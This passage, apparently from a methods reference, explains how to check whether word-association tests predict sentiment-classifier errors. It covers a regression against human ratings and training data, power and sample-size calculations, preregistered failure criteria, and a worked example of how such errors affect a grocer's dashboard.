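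A correlation between predicted and observed effects isn't enough, because a dictionary of human ratings might predict the errors equally well. A regression can compare the two:

$$E_w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_w + \beta_2 S_w + \beta_3 V_w + \beta_4 T_w + \varepsilon_w$$

$A_w$ and $S_w$ are the association and shift scores, $V_w$ is the human valence rating, and $T_w$ is the share of positive examples among the training reviews that contain the word. All four are differences from the control word, and $\varepsilon_w$ is the remaining error. $T_w$ is needed only for a fine-tuned model, where the results of Steed and colleagues suggest it may matter most. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are close to zero, the two tests add no information beyond the ratings and training data.

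The check needs many words, because each word counts as one observation. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 words, and a correlation of 0.2 requires about 194. Each word also needs many sentences. Suppose the classifier mislabels 30% of neutral sentences on average, and the true rates for different words have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 50 sentences per word, sampling error would limit even a perfect predictor's correlation with the measured error rates to about 0.61. With 200 sentences, the limit rises to 0.84 (these are this reference's own calculations).

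Researchers should decide in advance what counts as failure. For example, they could reject a test for a given classifier if the quarter of words with the most negative scores cause negative errors no more often than their controls. They should also repeat the check on another kind of text, since RoBERTa's error rate in Chen and colleagues' study was twice as high on one dataset as on another.

This result can be used to estimate the error in a real application. If "cheese" raises the share of neutral reviews labelled negative from 10% to 15%, and 30% of a grocer's neutral reviews mention it, the share of neutral reviews that the grocer's dashboard labels negative will be 1.5 percentage points too high (this reference's own calculation). The grocer can compare that figure with the differences the dashboard is supposed to detect.
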